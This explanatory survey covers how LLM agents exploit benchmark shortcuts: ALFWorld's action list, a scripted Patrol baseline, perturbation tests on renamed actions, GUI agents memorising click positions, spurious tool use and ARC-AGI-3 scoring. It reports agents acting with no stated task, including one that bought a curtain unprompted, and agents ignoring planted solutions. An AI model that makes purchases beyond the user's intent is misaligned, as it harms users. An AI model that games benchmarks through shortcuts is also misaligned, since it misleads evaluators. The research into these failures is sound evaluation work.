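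Shridhar and colleagues made 3,553 training games and two sets of test games. The 140 "seen" games repeat tasks and rooms from training but put the objects in different places. The 134 "unseen" games take place in new rooms. An agent normally has 50 steps, though some researchers allow fewer.

The game software can also output a list of the commands that would work at a given moment. *Multi²* (2026) notes that this list is optional, and Shridhar and colleagues decided not to use it. When they trained agents with it, the agents quickly overfitted and then solved nothing in the visual version of the games, where no such list exists. Their final agent wrote its own commands word by word, as did Micheli and Fleuret's GPT-2 model.

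Many later researchers put the list back. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, included it in every prompt, and *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) still does. According to *HeMeR* (2026), the list contains about 30 commands on average.

### The Patrol script

The script that found the bowl in cabinet 4 is Chen and Chen's Patrol. It plays as follows:

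1. It counts how often objects of the target's kind lay in each kind of place in the training games, and ranks the places in the new room accordingly.
2. It goes to the highest-ranked place and opens it if it is closed.
3. It checks whether the target is there. If not, it moves on to the next place.
4. When it finds the target, it runs a fixed series of commands for that type of task. To clean a bowl and put it in a cabinet, for example, it takes the bowl, cleans it at the sink and puts it in the cabinet.

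Patrol solved all 134 unseen games in an average of 9.7 steps, and 138 of the 140 seen games in an average of 11.4. ALFWorld's own hand-written expert program solved only 90.3% of the unseen games and 83.6% of the seen ones, even though it has direct access to the state of the game. *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026) reports that about 1,000 of the expert's successful runs averaged 17 actions, but these were on training games, so the comparison with Patrol is rough.

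Patrol used only about four of its average 9.7 steps per game to open doors and look in the wrong places. A player who always knew where the object was and never had to open anything would still need four steps to move an object (go, take, go, put) or to examine one under a lamp. Cleaning, heating or cooling would add two steps, and moving two objects one at a time would take eight. With the mix of tasks in the unseen games, this player would average about 5.6 steps.

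Patrol reached the step limit in both of the games it failed. In one game, a ladle was on the dining table, which Patrol had ranked below 27 cabinets. Going to each cabinet and opening it would take 54 steps, more than the limit allows. In the other, some of the CDs it needed were on a desk at the same location as the drawer where Patrol was standing. The command to go to the desk therefore returned "Nothing happens", and Patrol never looked at the desk.

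Shridhar and colleagues concluded that memorising sequences of actions can't work in ALFWorld, because an agent that received no feedback solved no games. They ran that test in the visual version, where even their main agent solved only 10% of the unseen games. Patrol does receive feedback, but it only needs to know whether the target is present and whether a container is closed.

The script's programmers also gave it a lot of knowledge, such as the fact that bowls get clean in sinks. A language model that learns these procedures from experience has learned something useful. But Patrol's perfect score shows that an agent can win every unseen game without planning anything new or remembering what else it saw.

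The frequency table's contribution is less clear, because Chen and Chen didn't run the same script with a random search order. That comparison would have shown how many steps the regular layouts save. A script with a random order would presumably still win many games, since it would only have to find the object within 50 steps.

### How the action list reveals the target

The agent can even check for the target without reading the description of the room, because the software lists only commands that would work. Feng and colleagues print a prompt in which the agent stands at a dining table that holds a cup, a peppershaker, a plate, a potato, a saltshaker, a soap bottle and a spoon. The list of permitted actions below the description includes seven "take" commands, one for each object.

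Chen and Chen therefore made a second version of Patrol that ignores the description and looks for the target only in the list. It also solved every unseen game, in 9.7 steps on average, and 97.1% of the seen games.

They then added false entries to the list, so that at every place the agent visited, it included a command to take each object of the target's kind, whether or not the object was there. The version that reads descriptions still solved every unseen game, but the version that reads the list fell to 18.7%, or 25 games. These were probably games in which the object was at the first stop. Episodes averaged 41.7 steps, so if every failure lasted 50 steps, the successes averaged only five or six.

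The list of available commands also shows whether the agent is holding an object. In a sample run from Feng and colleagues, a trained agent picks up an egg, carries it to the microwave and then writes that the egg is still on the countertop. It heats the egg anyway, explaining that the command to heat it is available. The software lists that command only when the agent is holding the egg, so the agent could choose correctly despite being wrong about where the egg was. This is only one run, and a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it chose.

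Researchers had noticed the problem before language models played these games. Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht (2021), in *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded*, pointed out that if "unlock box" is a permitted action, there must be a locked box. They studied a small network that learned to play text adventures by trial and error, choosing from a list of permitted actions. When they reduced each description to the name of the location, the network's best scores stayed similar in most of the twelve games, but its average score at the end of training fell from 21% to 12% of the maximum.

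In their best-known test, they hashed the text, replacing every description and command with a meaningless code. Two sentences that differed by one word got unrelated codes. A person could hardly play such a game, but the network averaged 25% of the maximum score, slightly more than with readable text. Hashing lowered its score in only one game, *Zork I*.

The network could do this because it was trained and tested on the same game, so it only had to memorise which code had led to reward in which situation. When Yao and colleagues moved it from *Zork I* to *Zork III*, its training on the codes gave it no advantage over starting from scratch. A version also trained to predict which action led from one description to another scored about three times as high on *Zork III*. *Revisiting the Roles of "Text" in Text Games* (2022) concluded that language matters more for some challenges in these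 games than for others, and that agents can benefit from combining both kinds of representation.

Memorised codes wouldn't help in ALFWorld's unseen rooms. The list-reading Patrol only has to match the word "bowl" in a command with the same word in the task.

### Measuring what an agent responds to

A script can succeed on ALFWorld, but that doesn't show how trained agents behave. To study the agents, Chen and Chen developed a set of tests called LOOKOUT. One part freezes a game at a given moment, edits what the agent sees and records whether its next action changes. The frozen moments come from games that the expert program solved, so every agent faces the same situations.

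| Situation | Edit | What the agent should now do | Number of situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target isn't here | Add it | Take it | 400 |
| The target is here | Remove it | Not try to take it | 247 |
| An action has just succeeded | Change the reply to "Nothing happens" | Try again | 381 |
| A container is closed | Show it as open and empty | Not open it | 348 |

The researchers make each edit in the description alone, in the action list alone, or in both. They measure the agent's responsiveness as

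R = σ × [P(action after the edit) − P(action before the edit)]

The action is the one that the edit makes right or wrong. The sign σ is +1 if the edit should make that action more likely and −1 if the edit should make it less likely. For example, if an agent takes a visible bowl in seven out of eight tries, but in only one out of eight after the bowl disappears from its input, then R = −(0.125 − 0.875) = 0.75. An agent that ignores the edit scores 0, and one that follows it completely scores 1.

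Chen and Chen tested two small open models, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, and four agents that other researchers had trained from them. The agents had learned by playing ALFWorld and receiving rewards. The training methods, PPO, GRPO and GiGPO, differ in how they work out which actions deserve credit for a success. GRPO compares whole attempts at the same game. GiGPO, which Feng and colleagues introduced, also compares different actions taken from the same situation. GiGPO's reward was 10 for solving the game and 0 for failing, with a small penalty for invalid commands, so no part of it depended on whether the agent read the description or the list.

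| Agent | Edit in description | Edit in list | Edit in both | "Nothing happens" in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, untrained on ALFWorld | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| 1.5B with PPO | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| 1.5B with GRPO | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| 1.5B with GiGPO | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| 7B, untrained on ALFWorld | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| 7B with GiGPO | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.03 |

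The first three columns of scores average over all four kinds of edit. The larger GiGPO agent responded twice as strongly to the description as to the list, while the smaller one did the reverse. As a check, Chen and Chen made edits that shouldn't matter, such as adding an unrelated object or changing the order of the objects. These edits changed the larger agent's actions about as much as sampling its answer again did.

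Scores for edits made in only one place need careful interpretation, because such edits make the input contradict itself. Feng and colleagues instruct their agents to choose an action from the list. If the description mentions a bowl but the list has no command to take it, an agent that has read both correctly has good reason not to try to take the bowl. The scores for editing only the description may therefore understate how much the agents read it.

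### Whole games with missing or false information

An agent that responds to one edit may still be unable to finish a game, so LOOKOUT also includes complete episodes. The table gives the percentage of the 134 unseen games each agent solved.

| Agent | Normal | Descriptions emptied | False list entries | Both | True hint | False hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, untrained on ALFWorld | 3.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9.0 | 0.0 |
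| 1.5B with PPO | 50.7 | 25.4 | 42.5 | 9.7 | 73.9 | 34.3 |
| 1.5B with GRPO | 60.5 | 18.7 | 49.3 | 6.7 | 77.6 | 38.8 |
| 1.5B with GiGPO | 79.1 | 52.2 | 61.2 | 25.4 | 91.8 | 61.9 |
| 7B, untrained on ALFWorld | 18.7 | 9.7 | 19.4 | 8.2 | 36.6 | 3.0 |
| 7B with GiGPO | 91.8 | 74.6 | 83.6 | 23.9 | 99.3 | 64.9 |

The 7B agent trained with GiGPO (GiGPO-7B) still solved 100 of the 134 games when every description in its prompt was empty. This is possible because the list alone contains enough information to win, as Patrol had shown. With false list entries and normal descriptions, the agent solved 112 games, so it seems to have learned to use either source. The edits to frozen moments suggest that it relies more on the description when it has both.

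When both were unreliable, its success fell to 23.9%. That is close to the list-reading Patrol's 18.7% with false entries, so the agent may have been doing much the same thing, going to a likely place and taking whatever was listed. A more careful agent could still have made progress by trying to take the target at each stop and checking whether the list changed, because a real success adds commands for using the object.

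The 1.5B agent trained with GRPO depended on the descriptions much more than the GiGPO agents did. It solved 60.5% of games normally but only 18.7% without descriptions. The normal success rate alone would not show this difference. GiGPO-7B showed the same pattern in the seen games as in the unseen ones. It solved 97.1% of the seen games normally, 78.6% without descriptions, 89.3% with false list entries and 35.0% with both changes.

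For the last two columns, Chen and Chen added a sentence to the task naming the target's supposed location. True hints raised GiGPO-7B's success rate to 99.3%, while false hints lowered it to 64.9%, or 36 fewer wins than in normal play. The agent went to the named place first in every unseen game, which Chen and Chen take as evidence that it follows what it is told over its learned search order.

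Checking the place named in the hint first is reasonable, though. A player that found nothing there and went back to its usual search would lose only a few steps. The agent failed to recover, and its short memory may be part of the reason. The prompt includes only the last two steps, but it always includes the task with its false hint. A few steps after the agent leaves the named place, the prompt no longer shows that it has already looked there.

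### Actions that fail

In the last whole-game test, taking, cleaning, heating, cooling or placing an object fails 30% of the time. The object stays as it was, and the game replies "Nothing happens". Patrol normally ignores such replies, and its success rate in the unseen games fell from 100% to 33.6%. That is about the probability that three actions in a row all succeed, which is 0.7³, or 34%. Tasks with two objects need more actions, and Patrol solved only 17.6% of those.

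Chen and Chen then added one rule to the script, telling it to repeat the action if the reply is "Nothing happens". Patrol again solved every unseen game, in 11.4 steps on average instead of 9.7.

GiGPO-7B repeated a failed action in only 13 of 403 cases, yet it solved 87.3% of the games. It usually responded to a failure only later, when the next command it needed was missing from the list. For example, if it had failed to pick up a bowl, the command to clean the bowl would be missing when it reached the sink. The delay added 7.4 steps per episode.

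The agent had little reason to learn to retry. In the ordinary ALFWorld game, a command that has just failed will normally fail again because nothing has changed, so trying something else is usually better. Shridhar and colleagues had to add a special procedure to stop their own agent from getting stuck repeating failed commands. In a real kitchen, a second attempt at gripping a bowl often works, so ignoring a failure message is a weakness there.

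The same problem affects the false list entries and, to some extent, the emptied descriptions. These agents were not trained under such conditions, so a failure could mean that they don't read their input properly or that the change was unfamiliar. Chen and Chen acknowledge this and propose training a control agent on altered games. If it learned to handle them, lack of exposure would explain much of the original agents' difficulty.

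All six models are also small and much weaker than today's leading ones, and each played every game only once. Agents that learned from demonstrations, or without the list, may read their input differently. Patrol's ranking also works only if objects lie in similar places from room to room, as they do in ALFWorld but not in TEACh. The basic test is easier to apply to other benchmarks, and Chen and Chen recommend publishing a scripted score beside every success rate.

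### Playing without the list

Removing the list, the obvious remedy, also takes away the exact wording of the commands. When Chen and Chen tried it, none of the agents solved any games. GiGPO-7B, for example, wrote "go to coffee table 1" when the game accepted only "coffeetable 1". They therefore didn't use this condition to measure perception. Adding false entries to the list tests perception better, because it hides where the target is but keeps the correct wording.

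In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured how the list affected Qwen2.5-7B before any training on the game. Over 64 attempts at each game, the model succeeded 11.48% of the time with the list and 0.02% without it, even though the prompt still described the command format. Without the list, 98% of its steps produced no valid action, compared with 63% with it. After further training, the best versions reached 37% with the list and 15% without. Without the list, the untrained model evidently struggled mostly to produce commands the game would accept. That is a separate skill from finding a bowl, and tests with rewritten commands also measure it.

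A model can learn the wording from demonstrations, as Micheli and Fleuret's GPT-2 did. In *MEMEX(RL)*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed the list because it "trivializes navigation". They were studying Memex, an agent that stores details outside its prompt and looks them up later, so they made the game harder in other ways too. They hid the opening description of the room, let the agent look around only once, and cut its summaries of earlier steps to 300 tokens. Their model, Qwen3-30B, solved 24.2% of these games before training and 85.6% after.

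The result shows that agents can do well without the list, but we can't tell how much harder the game is without it, because Wang and colleagues made the other changes at the same time. The other half of Chen and Chen's criticism still applies. Wang and colleagues changed what the agent could see but didn't report moving any objects, so once their agent knows what furniture is in the room, a search order learned from the training games should still help it.

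## Tests that change one part of the task for a trained agent

A perturbation test changes one part of a task or its interface and compares the agent's behaviour before and after, as Chen and Chen did with their LOOKOUT tests. If a game renames "take" to "grab", an agent that understands the command should play as before. But if the bowl now has to go in the fridge instead of the cabinet, the agent should stop heading for the cabinet. Researchers need to test both changes that should affect behaviour and changes that shouldn't, because an agent that never reads the task will behave the same however the task is reworded, and an agent that reacts to every new word can seem to respond to a new goal.

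### Renaming the commands

*What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* uses a method called PIPE, which renames the actions in 16 environments from two collections of agent tasks, AgentBench and AgentGym. The environments include a simulated online shop called WebShop, a set of science experiments called ScienceWorld, and ALFWorld. One version replaces every action name with a synonym, so "go to" becomes "navigate to". The other uses meaningless symbols such as z1 and z2. The change shouldn't matter, because the prompt still describes what each action does and the tasks stay the same. An agent that uses an old name gets an error message.

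The researchers wanted to know what models learn from trajectory fine-tuning, in which a strong model plays the tasks and a smaller one learns to imitate the records. The records and the test normally use the same names. A higher score after training could therefore mean that the model understands the actions better or that it has memorised how to write them. The score gap helps to separate these explanations:

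gap = (score with synonyms + score with symbols) / 2 − original score

The scores below are success rates or average rewards, out of 100.

| Environment and model | Original | Synonyms | Symbols | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (AgentBench): AgentLM-14B, fine-tuned | 61.2 | 4.44 | 3.08 | −57.4 |
| WebShop (AgentBench): GPT-3.5 | 46.0 | 56.4 | 50.5 | +7.5 |
| WebShop (AgentBench): GPT-5-mini | 36.2 | 34.2 | 1.25 | −18.5 |
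| ALFWorld (AgentGym): Qwen3-14B before fine-tuning | 50.5 | 49.0 | 45.0 | −3.5 |
| ALFWorld (AgentGym): Qwen3-14B after | 55.0 | 44.0 | 36.0 | −15.0 |
| ScienceWorld (AgentGym): Qwen3-14B before | 54.6 | 51.2 | 50.3 | −3.8 |
| ScienceWorld (AgentGym): Qwen3-14B after | 81.2 | 65.5 | 54.5 | −21.2 |
| WebShop (AgentGym): Qwen3-14B before | 9.6 | 9.4 | 9.7 | 0 |
| WebShop (AgentGym): Qwen3-14B after | 88.9 | 84.0 | 81.8 | −6.0 |

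When the names are changed, the fine-tuned model keeps more of its gains in some environments than in others. In ScienceWorld, fine-tuning added 26.6 points with the original names, 14.3 with synonyms and 4.2 with symbols. In AgentGym's WebShop, it added 79 points with the original names and 72 with symbols. In ALFWorld, it added 4.5 points with the original names, but with new names the fine-tuned model did worse than before training.

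The researchers suggest that agents learn what actions mean when there are few actions and many examples, and memorise the actions' names when there are many actions and few examples. This fits ScienceWorld, where PIPE renames 26 actions. But WebShop has only two actions in both collections, and AgentLM-14B's score collapsed there while Qwen3-14B's barely fell. AgentLM-14B is built on an older model, Llama 2, and was trained on different records, so either could explain the difference.

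GPT-5-mini's WebShop score fell almost to zero with symbols, even though the researchers hadn't trained it, so this kind of fine-tuning isn't the only thing that can make agents fragile. GPT-3.5 did well with symbols, which shows that the task was still solvable. WebShop has been public since 2022 and may have been part of GPT-5-mini's own training, or the symbols may have hurt its performance for some other reason. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* first stated that fine-tuning "substantially amplifies" reliance on the interface. The later conference version states that it "can amplify" this reliance, which fits the results better.

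### Counting which name an agent prefers

The fine-tuned agents often kept using the old names. In one WebShop episode, an agent wrote "click" to choose a colour, received a message telling it to use "press", and wrote "click" again to choose a size. In ScienceWorld with synonyms, the small model Gemma3-4B used old names 0.15 times per task before fine-tuning and 13 times after. This shows a strong habit, but an agent that writes "click" may still know what "press" means.

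To measure the habit, the researchers let both names work and calculated the agent's Interface Reliance (IR):

IR = exp[(1/K) × Σ ln((oₖ + 1) / (sₖ + 1))]

where K is the number of tasks, and oₖ and sₖ are the numbers of times the agent used original names and synonyms in task k. Adding 1 avoids dividing by zero. An IR of 1 means no preference, and an IR of 3 means that the agent used the original names roughly three times as often. The researchers ran every test twice, listing the original names first in one run and the synonyms first in the other.

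The formula is a geometric mean, which stops a single long task from dominating the result. Suppose an agent uses the original name 20 times in one task and the synonym once in another, and makes no other calls. The two ratios are 21 and 0.5. Their ordinary average is 10.75, while their geometric mean is 3.2.

| Interface Reliance | ALFWorld, before → after fine-tuning | ScienceWorld, before → after |
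|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 0.99 → 4.37 | 0.88 → 7.69 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.99 → 1.75 | 0.22 → 4.20 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.00 → 1.42 | 0.53 → 2.65 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.02 → 1.13 | 0.79 → 3.94 |

An agent with a low IR can still do worse when the old names stop working. Qwen3-14B had a low IR in ALFWorld but lost 15 points. In AgentBench's WebShop, the AgentLM model that lost 57 points had an IR of exactly 1. An agent that calls neither name also gets an IR of 1, because its ratio is (0 + 1) / (0 + 1), so researchers should report the number of calls too.

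### Whether the changed task is harder

A score could also fall because the renamed task is harder for all models. The untrained models control for this. In AgentGym's ALFWorld, the gaps of the four open models lay between −3.5 and +3.5 before fine-tuning and between −14 and −24 after. But a model that scores close to zero can't fall much, and Gemma3-4B started at only 7.5%. Qwen3-14B is the fairest comparison because its original scores before and after training were similar.

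Several reviewers checked that the synonyms kept the meaning of each action, but some are still awkward, such as "unseal" for opening a drawer and "bag" for listing what the agent is carrying. The IR test avoids this problem because an agent that finds a synonym confusing can use the original name. However, a high IR could then partly reflect a sensible preference for the clearer word. The untrained models mostly showed no such preference, which is evidence against this explanation.

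These controls can't rule out that a fine-tuned agent fails only because the renamed actions are new to it. The control agent that Chen and Chen propose would help here too. Small gaps in score should also be read with caution in some environments. For example, AgentGym has only 25 mazes, so one maze changes the score by four points.

### Screens with a missing button

Removing the object an agent needs should change its behaviour. In *Agent-ScanKit*, Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested this with agents that operate phones and computers by looking at screenshots. They compared 18 open models on existing benchmarks, then altered steps that the agents had got right. In some screenshots they blacked out the button the agent should click, and in others they erased it and filled the gap to match its surroundings. They also zoomed in on the quarter of the screen that contained the button,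 which kept it visible but changed its position.

| | Clicks near the old position: blacked out | Erased | Zoomed in | Fall in success after zooming (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguvis-7B | 99.5% | 97.2% | 0.7% | 47.0 |
| OS-Genesis-8B | 98.8% | 98.7% | 95.6% | 96.2 |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 46.0% | 56.0% | 1.3% | 42.9 |

A click counts as "near" if it is within 50 pixels of the agent's original click. Cheng and colleagues conclude that these agents often rely more on memorised positions than on reasoning. The tests with missing buttons are weak evidence for this, because an agent could still infer from the rest of the screen where a button belongs. A person who saw a black patch under a password box might click it too.

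The zoomed screens are more informative than the screens with the button missing, on which Aguvis-7B and OS-Genesis-8B had almost identical results. After the zoom, Aguvis-7B moved its clicks, while OS-Genesis-8B kept clicking in the old place. OS-Genesis-8B therefore does seem to rely on memorised coordinates. Aguvis-7B evidently uses the picture, although it often fails to find the button in an unfamiliar view.

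The agents also differed in how they used instructions. For steps that involved typing or opening an app, Cheng and colleagues replaced the instruction with a different one and checked whether the agent still took the original action. An agent that follows instructions should do so much less often. The rate fell by 97.7 points for GUI-Owl-7B but only 6.6 for Aguvis-7B, which mostly still took the original action.

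In another test, the researchers removed the screen and kept only the instruction. UI-TARS-1.5-7B still made about 98% of the "wait" decisions correctly. Cheng and colleagues call this a shortcut, but the instruction for such a step may simply tell the agent to wait, in which case it doesn't need the screen.

### Goals and clues that agents pass over

Current models can also keep acting after the task is removed. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) stopped episodes partway through, replaced the task with "xxxx" and asked models for the next step, telling them they could ask a question instead. GPT-5.6-Sol took an action in 81% of its responses in ALFWorld, 37% in ScienceWorld and 95% in WebShop. In ALFWorld, it acted in 99.7% of responses when the history pointed to a definite next step, such as opening a safe after carrying a phone to it,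 and in 28.9% when it still had a choice to make.

Opening the safe is a reasonable guess, and the agent can easily close it again, but buying something is riskier. In one WebShop episode, Qwen3.5-Plus wrote that nobody had stated the goal, treated the grey curtain it had selected earlier as what the user wanted, and bought it.

Giving the agent a new goal is a clearer test than removing the old one. Liu and colleagues kept the agent's history but replaced its task with a complete new one that made the original next action wrong. They replayed the episodes to confirm that the agent could still carry out the new task. In one case, a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B was at a drawer, holding a phone, when they changed its task to putting two phones in the safe. It restated the new task correctly and then put the phone in the drawer.

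Agents can also fail to use helpful information they see. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions in three benchmarks. In AppWorld, where agents manage simulated email, calendars and other apps, they added a command and described it in the help text as giving the complete solution to the task. The model gpt-oss-120b saw this description in 97.5% of runs but called the command in only 0.5%. In Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the solution was a file in the agent's working folder. The same model saw the file in 81% of runs and opened or ran it in 37%.

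The researchers checked whether the agents distrusted the solution or couldn't use it. A second model read the reasoning from runs where agents saw the solution but didn't use it, and found no case of suspicion. In AppWorld, gpt-oss-120b didn't mention the solution in 78% of these runs. In Terminal-Bench, use of the solution file rose to 53% when a message prompted the agent to reflect after first seeing it, and to 95% when the task told the agent to run it. This shows that the agents could use the solutions. But ignoring a planted answer isn't always a fault, because training against cheating could teach a model to leave such files alone without explaining why. A useful clue that isn't the answer would be a fairer test.

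### How imitation can reward a routine

Fine-tuning on records of an expert's actions rewards a model for predicting what the expert did next. Suppose that in every record where the expert stands at a cabinet with a clean bowl, it puts the bowl inside. A model can predict this by checking the task or by learning that clean bowls go into the nearest cabinet. Both methods work equally well on these records, so the training doesn't favor checking the task. To favor it, the records would have to include cases where the same situation calls for different actions under different tasks.

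Liu and colleagues found signs of this when they fine-tuned seven models. As training went on, the models gave less attention to the words of the task and more to the current observation. Attention is a number inside the network that controls how much one piece of text draws on another. This shift isn't proof by itself, because later words can carry information about the task forward. But in most of the settings tested, the models also became more likely to repeat an old action after the task changed. Having the model restate the task in its training examples didn't solve the problem.

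Their remedy adds a penalty to the training. For each record, they measure how badly the model predicts the expert's response under the real task, L(real), and under a similar but different one, L(other). The ratio r = L(other) / L(real) should be high if the model uses the task. The penalty is

0.3 × max(0, ln r₀ − ln r)

where r₀ is the ratio before training. If the ratio was 2 at the start and has dropped to 1.25, the penalty is 0.3 × ln(2 / 1.25) ≈ 0.14. If it has stayed at 2 or risen, there is no penalty. On kinds of task held out of training, Qwen3-8B's average success rose from 42.5% to 47.6%. Replacing the task with a random one gave little or no benefit, perhaps because the response already made no sense under an unrelated task.

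Engländer and colleagues suggest another reason why imitation can teach agents to ignore clues. In an expert's records, the environment nearly always returns what the expert was looking for, so the model gets little practice at noticing anything else. They compared two versions of one model on AppWorld, one trained on AppWorld's own tasks and the other on a broader set of command-line tasks. The AppWorld-trained version solved more tasks on a single attempt (44% against 35%) but used the planted solution less often (in 3.7% of runs against 6.3%). With ten attempts per task, the broadly trained version solved slightly more tasks, which suggests that the narrow training had made the agent's attempts more alike.

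But more imitation doesn't always strengthen a routine. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* tracked Qwen3-8B through eight passes over its training records. On database tasks, the model's scores with renamed actions fell at first and later recovered, although the training never used the new names. On ScienceWorld, the gap between its scores with the original and renamed actions remained.

### How reinforcement learning can reward a routine

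Reinforcement learning usually rewards the result of an episode, so a useless action doesn't reduce the reward if the agent still succeeds. An agent would get the full reward even if it searched the web for a sum, ignored what it found and then calculated the answer correctly.

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately created such a habit in a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. They trained it on 500 factual questions, for which web search is useful, and 500 maths problems, for which running Python code is useful. In each run, they added a false cue to every question of one kind, such as a label naming a web index on the factual questions. They then put the cue on questions of the other kind and counted unnecessary tool calls.

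| Cue and the questions that carried it in training | Tool measured | Change in use when the cue appears on the other kind of question (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Search-like cue on factual questions | Web search | +7.7 to +39.2 |
| Code-like cue on maths problems | Python | −0.3 to +5.2 |
| Code-like cue on factual questions | Web search | 0 to +3.5 |
| Search-like cue on maths problems | Python | −1.2 to +2.2 |

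The web-index label had the largest effect. The agent searched on 40.1% of simple maths problems with the label and 0.9% without it. The small rises in Python use mean little, since a model trained without any cue showed rises of up to 5.3 points.

Yang and colleagues explain the difference by how well the agent had learned each tool. During training, its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while its accuracy on maths stayed between 45% and 50%. The agent learned to follow the false cue only for search, the tool it had learned to use well. The third row shows that learning the tool well wasn't enough, because the cue also had to suggest the tool. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on two tools, one small model and one training run per condition, so some other difference between search and Python could be responsible.

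The needless searches would have been hard to detect from answer scores, because the agent was right on the harder maths problems 53.4% of the time with the web-index label and 54.0% without it. These searches almost disappeared when the researchers used another model to judge each tool call and subtracted 0.5 from the reward for every unnecessary one.

Reinforcement learning can also make an agent's written reasoning less dependent on the situation. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, call this template collapse. Researchers often check that a model's reasoning stays varied by measuring its entropy, but that can miss the problem. If X is the input and Z is the reasoning, then

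H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

H(Z) is the total variety of the reasoning, H(Z | X) is the variety for a given input, and I(X; Z), the mutual information, is how much the reasoning reveals about the input. An agent that picks one of eight stock paragraphs at random has three bits of variety, but its reasoning reveals nothing about the input. To estimate the mutual information, Wang and colleagues tested whether they could match each piece of reasoning to the input that produced it. With 64 inputs, they would match stock paragraphs correctly one time in 64. In their training runs, this measure fell before the success rate did.

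Their explanation starts with how training compares attempts. In a common method, a model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt gets credit equal to its reward minus the group's average. If four of eight attempts succeed, the successes get +0.5 and the failures −0.5. If all eight succeed, every attempt gets 0, so training doesn't correct a routine that always works. The model is then shaped only by the parts of training that keep it close to its starting point and keep its wording varied. These act the same way on every input, so the reasoning gradually loses the details specific to each input.

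To test this, Wang and colleagues sorted tasks by how much the rewards varied between attempts and trained a separate model on each quarter. The model trained on the quarter with the most variation had the highest success rate and mutual information, and both fell steadily as the variation decreased. Training mainly on tasks with varied rewards also raised the success rate of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, from 12.9% to 28.9% on a box-pushing puzzle. The benefit disappeared in a game where chance largely determined the agent's moves, because the rewards then varied with luck. The measure covers only what the agent writes before it acts. An agent can write the same paragraph in every kitchen and still open the right cabinet, so researchers need to test its actions separately.

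## Scoring agents by the number of actions: ARC-AGI-3

A fixed search order wins ALFWorld games in about ten steps, so a low step count there is poor evidence of understanding. ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small video games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, scores players on how many levels they finish and how few actions they take compared with people. Players get no instructions and have to work out each game's rules and aim by playing. Every game has its own regularities, and the designers want to know how quickly an agent can learn them.

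### Games without instructions

The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes on the screen between moves, so quick reactions don't help. The prompt for models, included in the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), contains instructions for replying but no information about the game except that the goal is to win.

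The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far. An agent that learns on level 1 what a key does can use that knowledge for the rest of the game, but it cannot reuse a memorised list of moves on the next level. The same is true of the changing games in Learn2Play Bench.

The designers tried to remove patterns that would carry over from other games or from everyday life. The games contain no letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go". The designers consider two games too similar if one program that solves both is at most half as long as two separate programs combined. Except for first levels, they also aimed for levels that random play would solve at most once in 10,000 tries. Random play beats the first level of one game, ls20, once in 355 tries.

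Only 25 of the games are public. Another 55 are "semi-private", and the foundation uses them to test commercial models through the companies' servers, which carries a small risk of leaks. It reserves the last 55 for its annual competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly use different mechanics. To show how little a public score proves, the foundation released a program that gets 100% on the public games by replaying people's moves. Replaying works without any understanding of the games because they always respond to the same moves in the same way.

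### From actions to a score

The foundation calls its score Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE. The idea comes from success weighted by path length, but RHAE compares the agent with people instead of with the shortest path, and it squares the ratio. For each level the agent completes,

level score = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

where a is the agent's number of actions and h is the human baseline. If the baseline is 10 actions, an agent that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. An unfinished level scores 0. The equation printed in the paper squares the 1.15 as well, which would allow a level score of 1.32, but the paper's text and the official documentation both give 1.15 as the maximum.

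ARC Prize sets the baseline for a level at the median number of actions taken by the first-time players who completed it. If the number of players is even, it uses the higher of the two middle counts, so with four players the baseline is the third-lowest count. Every move that affects the game counts as an action, but reasoning and tool use do not.

Later levels count for more:

game score = Σ (level number × level score) / Σ (level number)

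The game score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. The final score is the average over all games. Here is an example with five levels:

| Level | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| 3 | 20 | 16 | 1.15 (1.56 without the cap) |
| 4 | 30 | 25 | 1.15 (1.44 without the cap) |
| 5 | 40 | 50 | 0.64 |

The weighted sum is 13.5 out of 15, so the agent scores 90%. Its ten extra actions on level 1 lowered its score by only 5 points, so an agent can explore at the start without losing much if it later uses what it learned. If it had failed level 5, the other levels would have given it 68.7%, but its score would have been capped at 10/15, or 66.7%, the limit for completing four levels out of five.

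At launch, the baseline was the second-best player's action count, and the score on each level was capped at 1. The foundation changed both in April 2026, and *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains why. In at least one level, an early choice could rule out the shortest solution before the player could know it, so a baseline set by one of the best players rewarded luck. The cap also meant that a player who fell short of the baseline on one level couldn't reach 100%, even after beating it by a wide margin on all the others. Under the old cap, the agent in the example would score 83%. Together, the changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point, and the squared ratio stayed the same.

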